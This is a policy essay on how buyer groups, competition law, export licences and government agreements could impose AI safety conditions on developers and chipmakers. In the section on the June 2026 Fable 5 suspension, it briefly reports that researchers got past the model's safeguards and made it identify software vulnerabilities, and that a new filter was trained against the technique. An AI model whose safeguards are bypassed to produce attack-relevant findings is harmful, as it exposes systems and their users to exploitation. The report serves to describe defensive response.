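In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, known as the horizontal guidelines, the European Commission accepts genuine joint purchasing, in which companies negotiate together with a supplier who knows they are doing so. The group may threaten to stop buying while it negotiates. The Commission considers market power unlikely in most cases if the members' combined share is at most 15% in both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. A larger group isn't automatically illegal, but needs a detailed assessment.

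In a buyer cartel, the members agree on terms among themselves and then each deals with the supplier alone. The Commission treats this as illegal whatever its effects and however small the members' market share. One of its examples of a cartel is five recycling companies with only 12% of the market for used mobile phones that agree on a maximum price. The Competition Law Association knows of seven decisions by the Commission and 11 by national authorities against buyer cartels in twenty years, with fines of up to €799 million.

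The Commission distinguishes two kinds of boycott. In a vertical boycott, buyers agree to avoid certain suppliers. If they do so over product characteristics, production processes or working conditions, the boycott is generally illegal only if it harms competition in practice. A horizontal boycott aims to drive a competitor of the buyers out of the market, and is illegal by its nature. These rules suggest how the Commission would treat some possible compute agreements.

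| What the companies do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Banks appoint an agent to negotiate safety terms with a developer on their behalf | Genuine joint purchasing, usually lawful for a small group |
| Banks secretly agree on terms, then each negotiates alone | At risk of being a buyer cartel |
| Insurers agree not to buy models that have had no outside test | Vertical boycott, judged on its effects |
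| Hyperscalers write chip terms designed to shut out a neocloud | Horizontal boycott, illegal |
| Developers agree to delay their next models | Probably illegal as a limit on output or innovation |

A large group of banks would probably stay well below 15% of the market for AI services. A group of hyperscalers would account for several times that share of chip purchases. It could argue that Nvidia has bargaining power of its own, and the Commission considers harm less likely when the supplier does. But the hyperscalers compete with one another to sell cloud services, and the Commission worries that companies that buy most of their inputs together will stop competing on price.

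### What has replaced the withdrawn American guidance

The United States once had similar thresholds. Under health care guidance from 1996, the authorities would not normally challenge joint purchasing by hospitals if the purchases made up less than 35% of a product's sales and cost each member less than 20% of its revenue. Lawyers in other industries relied on the guidance too. The Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) followed in July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors.

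Neither has a replacement yet. The agencies asked for public comments in February 2026 (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026) and were still working on new guidelines in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). Companies therefore have to rely on court decisions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that buying cooperatives usually make markets more efficient, and that courts should not automatically condemn one for expelling a member unless it has market power or controls something its rivals need.

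Safety is a surprisingly weak defence in American competition cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A 1988 case shows why judges are wary of safety arguments. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its safety code.

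A buyer group would do better to argue that its terms help competition. Customers can't easily test a frontier model themselves, so a common test lets them compare products. One shared audit also costs less than fifty separate ones. The group should leave its members free to choose their suppliers, quantities and prices, and let independent experts write the test.

European law offers a more direct route through what the Commission calls sustainability standards, which can include an agreement to buy only sustainably made inputs. Such a standard is unlikely to harm competition if anyone interested can help write it, nobody outside has to follow it, members can go beyond it, latecomers can join, and members exchange only the information they need. It must also either cover no more than 20% of the market or cause no significant price rise or loss of quality. Nobody has tested whether AI safety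 counts as sustainability, but these conditions are still a good template.

Members must also stay free to exceed the standard. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required.

### The dispute over AI developers in 2026

AI developers have already been sued under competition law. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask the government for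 rules.

Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver for safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senators had pursued a similar narrow exemption earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out supporting an exemption, and the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

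Most competition experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

A group of developers that set safety terms for the compute they rent could plausibly defend those terms as a security standard if they covered only a data centre's locks and staff checks. Terms that limited how much compute each member could use would be an agreement among competitors to hold back their products, even if they were written into a purchase contract.

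### How private buyers have set standards

Companies have often required the businesses they deal with to take safety measures. The results depended heavily on who checked compliance and what happened to businesses that did not comply.

In 2004 the main payment-card companies merged their security rules into one standard for every business that handles card data. The card companies impose the standard on banks by contract, and the banks impose it on shops in the same way. If a shop leaks card numbers, the card company can fine its bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. The standard spread worldwide because few shops can do without cards, but compliance has been uneven. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that 55% of them fully met it between annual reviews in 2016, but only 28% in 2019. An assessor certified the American retailer Target as compliant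 about two months before hackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it in late 2013.

The card companies had power because they sold a service that shops needed. In the AI chip market, Nvidia has that kind of power and its customers don't.

Supplier codes are closer to a purchase condition. Apple limits its suppliers' employees to 60 hours a week in normal circumstances. By Apple's own figures, suppliers met the limit 38% of the time in 2011 and 92% in 2012, after Apple began tracking the hours of more than a million workers. Other codes have had less effect. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) studied Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that conditions at almost 80% of them had stayed the same or got worse.

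Codes also fail when the buyer doesn't know where its goods are being made. In November 2012 a fire at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh killed at least 112 people. An auditor for Walmart had flagged the factory as a serious risk in 2011. Walmart said it had since stopped authorising the factory, but that a supplier had used it without permission.

Five months later, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. More than 200 clothing companies eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with trade unions that covered about 1,600 factories. Independent engineers inspected each factory and published what they found. The companies had to help factories afford repairs and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. By 2018 the factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards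 found in the first inspections, and the companies had cut off more than a hundred suppliers.

Only the buyers can enforce an ordinary supplier code, but the Accord let unions take a clothing company to binding arbitration. The unions brought two cases, one of which ended in a $2.3 million settlement. Members also couldn't profit by quietly buying from a factory that the others had dropped. Walmart didn't join, and helped found a rival scheme that gave unions no power to take its members to arbitration.

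Bangladeshi factories depended on the companies in the Accord and could not easily replace lost orders. A compute group would lack that advantage, at least against Nvidia. A group of banks would have more leverage over AI developers.

### What a government could add

A government could first tell companies whether it would challenge their buyer group on antitrust grounds. In the United States, a group can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge the plan. In April 2020, the department answered within about a week when medical supply companies wanted to cooperate on protective equipment during the pandemic. A letter doesn't stop private lawsuits like the one against the AI developers, but it would help a group defend itself.

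The European Commission can write similar letters in new or unresolved cases. In July 2025 it gave one to a group of port companies, led by APM Terminals, that wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment together and agree on minimum specifications. Banks seeking a common security specification for AI services could cite that letter.

American law gives companies stronger protection. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives those who follow them a defence against competition claims. Officials have to supervise the meetings. American oil companies have a similar defence when they help carry out the IEA's emergency plans. A government that used this route for AI would have to show that the agreement served national defence. It would also face the objection that it was protecting the largest companies from competition.

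Legal protection alone would not make the group credible, because members could still write weak terms. A government could supply the standard and the testers, perhaps from Britain's AI Security Institute, so that hyperscalers and developers didn't set and run their own tests. It could also make every member disclose its investments in suppliers, and bar those with large stakes from voting on the terms. Most importantly, it could sign the agreement itself, with the same right to arbitration that the unions had in Bangladesh.

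Banks are the best place to start because they are already required to have audit rights over some of their suppliers. Since January 2025, DORA, an EU law on digital resilience, has required banks and insurers to secure inspection and audit rights from technology companies that support their critical work, and they can pool those audits. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, started a group in 2017 that audits cloud companies on behalf of European financial institutions. Supervisors could ask such groups to include frontier models and the sites that run them. The audits would cover only the services the banks use, but developers would have to admit examiners they had not chosen.

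## Export controls and the power of the seller's government

The United States government can attach conditions to AI chips more effectively than any customer, because it can forbid the sale. American export rules already require some foreign buyers to screen their users, secure their buildings and disclose who rents the machines. These terms are meant mainly to keep computing power from China, and few concern how safely anyone develops AI.

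### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

US export law can cover an Nvidia chip that ships from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Malaysia and never enters the United States. This is because the "foreign direct product rule" extends the law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery. Every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so the rule would probably also cover a powerful AI chip that a European company designed and TSMC made.

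The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which countries and customers exporters need a licence to sell to. It can grant a licence on conditions that the buyer has to meet. BIS can blacklist a buyer that breaks them, cutting it off from American technology. The duties still apply when someone resells a chip, which a purchase contract can't achieve. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres abroad get advance approval to receive chips if they accepted checks such as on-site reviews and regular reports.

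A licence condition also works when the chipmaker has other customers waiting. In the earlier worked example, such a chipmaker would accept conditions costing it at most 10 on an order of 10 units. If a government imposed the same condition on every sale, the chipmaker could not avoid it by selling to someone else, and would keep selling as long as the condition cost less than its whole margin of 20 per unit, or 200 on the same order. However, BIS controls only exports, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, where Nvidia can sell without a licence.

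### The licensing rules in December 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that a new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds new controls.

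| Destination or customer | Does the sale need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Most of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada | No, unless the customer or its parent company has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo |
| Countries on US lists for security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, such as Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Thailand | Yes, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company |
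| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for the government and approved companies |
| China, chips such as Nvidia's H200 | Yes, and BIS decides case by case |
| China, more powerful chips | Yes, and BIS normally refuses |
| A data centre anywhere that provides a lot of compute to companies from China or other embargoed countries | Yes |

The last row shows the main new restriction in the November rule. Chinese companies could previously rent chips abroad that they could not import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold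 for systemic risk.

The duty also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, even if it had no part in the original sale. Operators that were already doing so have until about February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule requires operators to know who their large customers are. A government could use the same licensing and customer checks for safety by asking whether a customer has submitted its large models to outside testing, as well as where it is headquartered.

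Buyers get little warning of rule changes. American law exempts export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first, and BIS published the November rule only days before it took effect. A Brazilian ministry that wants its own Nvidia cluster now needs a licence from BIS, while Amazon can put the same chips in a Brazilian data centre if the exporter reports the transaction. This encourages countries to rent from American companies instead of owning machines, which leaves them fewer ways to enforce their own conditions.

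### What the United States has asked for in return

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in exchange for licences. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market and had no other obvious customers for it, so it was better off giving up 15% of the revenue than not selling, as the bargaining model predicts.

The legal basis for the revenue share was weak. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law bars fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement. When President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in December, he asked for a 25% share. In January 2026 the government imposed a 25% tariff on such chips entering the United States on their way to China, which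 is easier to defend because it taxes an import.

The licences for H200-class chips carry many other conditions. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter has to certify that:

- sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users
- shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States
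- the buyer screens its users and limits remote access
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment

The exporter also has to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The laboratory may not have a financial interest in any party to the sale, and it must pick the sample itself. A buyer group could apply both rules to the outside evaluators who test AI models. The guarantee for American customers is the kind of priority the EU failed to get in its first vaccine contracts.

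In the Gulf, the United States used licences to decide who owns and runs the data centres. Under a May 2025 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised to tighten its protections against smuggling and to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, the Emirati G42 and the Saudi Humain, if they met security and reporting requirements.

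By July 2026 the terms had become more generous and more intrusive. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies import advanced chips without a licence, but doesn't automatically extend that right to state-owned companies. BIS also approved two Emirati AI companies, which must become American companies by April 6, 2027 or apply again to keep their status. This condition applies to the whole company, and no ordinary customer could impose it.

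The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump set up in July 2025, offers foreign countries packages of chips, models and applications with federal financing and faster licences. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, advised the Commerce Department to add customer checks, cybersecurity requirements and protections against smuggling to any package that gives a country direct access to a lot of compute. It prefers American-run cloud services for countries that aren't close allies, because the provider can record usage and withdraw access.

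IFP also suggests including tools that let governments evaluate AI models themselves. It presents these mainly as a way to win trust in American products, but they could help a buyer group more than the other guardrails would, because a group that could run its own tests would not have to rely on the developer's reports.

### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions: Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for selected organisations that defend computer systems, with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern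 behind it. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests. On June 26 the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

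Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, report serious ways of bypassing those safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research. These commitments partly extended existing cooperation, but they resemble the firm-wide conditions a buyer group would want. The government had far more leverage than a customer would, because it had stopped Anthropic from selling the model to anyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, calls this the first time a government intervention had suspended general access to a model. The US had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

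Allied governments could do little except object. Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* (2026) reports that the European Commission was assessing the effects and said such measures should not discriminate against partners. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that others can switch off. IAPP's article also criticises the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by the threat they pose, since it did not cover American cybercriminals. The Decoder reported that European experts agreed the shutdown was a wake-up call but disagreed on how to respond.

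A purchase contract would not have kept the service running. Anthropic had to obey the order, and contracts commonly excuse a supplier that can't perform because of a government order. The order would also have stalled a buyer group's safety checks if the group's contract had relied on Britain's AI Security Institute to test later versions of Fable 5. The institute had tested the model's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff are foreign nationals under American law.

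The November rule removed the export category for AI model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The US government could still order another suspension, because the June order was a letter to one company under national security powers. A buyer group should therefore seek both a clause in the developer's contract and an agreement with the US government that the group's evaluators keep their access during any future suspension.

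### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

The United States also coordinates allies through Pax Silica, an initiative it launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, Australia, South Korea and Kazakhstan. The initiative gives members access to shared investment projects and encourages them to coordinate export controls, but none of its terms are binding.

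Last August, the State Department drafted a letter warning partners against joining conflicting initiatives, in an attempt to make membership mean more. The draft was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed a looser "AI Opportunity Statement" in June, and it said, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in chips, had prompted the concern by joining both Pax Silica and China's rival framework.

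A buyer group of American allies wouldn't necessarily conflict with Pax Silica. But if the US government disliked the group's terms, it could offer one member a better deal to stay out. In the earlier example of five countries sharing the cost of an audit, each gains 8 more from a full group than from buying alone. If the agreement needed all five signatures, any favour worth more than 8, such as faster licences, would make one country refuse, and the agreement would fail. The Emirates' special status shows that the United States can give one country much better access than its neighbours. The group could reduce this risk by requiring fewer signatures or by keeping to conditions that the US government already supports.

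### Chinese chips and open-weight models as alternatives

Huawei is the most obvious alternative for buyers who want to depend less on the United States for chips, but at its late-2025 pace it would ship only about 528,000 H100-equivalents a year, mostly to Chinese companies. The seven European gigafactories alone would need slightly more than that, by the earlier estimate.

Buying from Huawei would also have legal risks, because BIS warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export law. IFP judges that China is far behind in deploying chips at scale but could compete in smaller markets by bundling modest numbers of chips with other technology. Chinese chips could therefore suit a developing country that needs a few hundred processors, but not a large buyer group.

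Open-weight models are a better alternative because no one can switch off a model that a government has already downloaded. Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It reproduced the vulnerabilities from the Amazon report, so the gap with the leading models was small for that task.

*Import Imperatives*, Leicht's essay on how middle powers should buy AI, argues that open models are unreliable as a main source because they are usually a generation behind the best models and developers could stop releasing them once countries depend on them. Both objections are weaker for the backup models that a compute reserve would run.

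Open models have drawbacks for safety, though. Anyone can remove their safeguards, and a buyer that downloads a model for free has no payment to withhold from the developer. Open models also need chips to run on, so they make a government less dependent on American developers but not on American hardware.

### Bargaining for supply, and for joint terms

Leicht argues that middle powers can't realistically build frontier models and should negotiate national agreements to import them. He distinguishes three risks, each with its own remedy.

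| Risk | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|
| The seller raises prices or offers weaker models | Avoid being tied to one vendor, so that competition limits prices |
| The seller diverts scarce computing power to other uses | Use providers in several countries and build some domestic capacity |
| The exporting country cuts off access | Keep secure domestic infrastructure for vital work and a less advanced allied developer as a fallback |

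Leicht compares the last risk to Russia's use of its energy exports and calls a cutoff a "nuclear option", because it would ruin the exporter's reputation. The June suspension was less dramatic and perhaps more likely to recur. It lasted less than three weeks and resulted from a security concern, not a quarrel with the countries that lost access.

His agreements would use the government's bargaining power to secure supply, which would leave less of it for safety terms. But he wants the agreements to set conditions for private contracts as well as government ones. If a national agreement required outside testing of every model that a developer sold to the country's companies, the condition would cover far more revenue than the government's own spending. It would also look more like regulation, so the government might need a new law.

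Leicht also urges middle powers to negotiate jointly and use their control of bottlenecks in the supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, and South Korea has memory chips. China has shown that such control can win concessions. In autumn 2025, it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. In the truce that followed, the United States agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

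Allies would find such a threat much harder to carry out. If South Korea held back memory from Nvidia, South Korean companies would lose their best customer. If the Netherlands stopped deliveries of ASML machines, it would hurt Taiwan as well as the United States, and TSMC could keep running its existing machines for some time. ASML also depends on American parts, including the light source for its most advanced machines, so the United States could retaliate.

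Allies may gain more by bargaining with help that the United States already wants. American controls on China work much better when the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of their own chipmaking machines, as both began to do in 2023. In return for further restrictions, the two countries could ask the United States to put safety conditions into its export licences. They could start from Belfield's proposal that only countries with certified oversight of frontier AI may import advanced chips.

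Such joint terms would be stronger than anything allied buyers could get alone, because Nvidia couldn't escape them by selling to another foreign customer. They would still leave a large gap if they applied only to exports. IFP reports that American companies accounted for more than half of investment in AI data centres outside the United States as of 2025, and the November rule exempts qualifying American buyers in the five newly restricted countries. Most frontier developers also train at home. To reach them, the allies would have to persuade the United States to apply the same safety conditions to its own companies.
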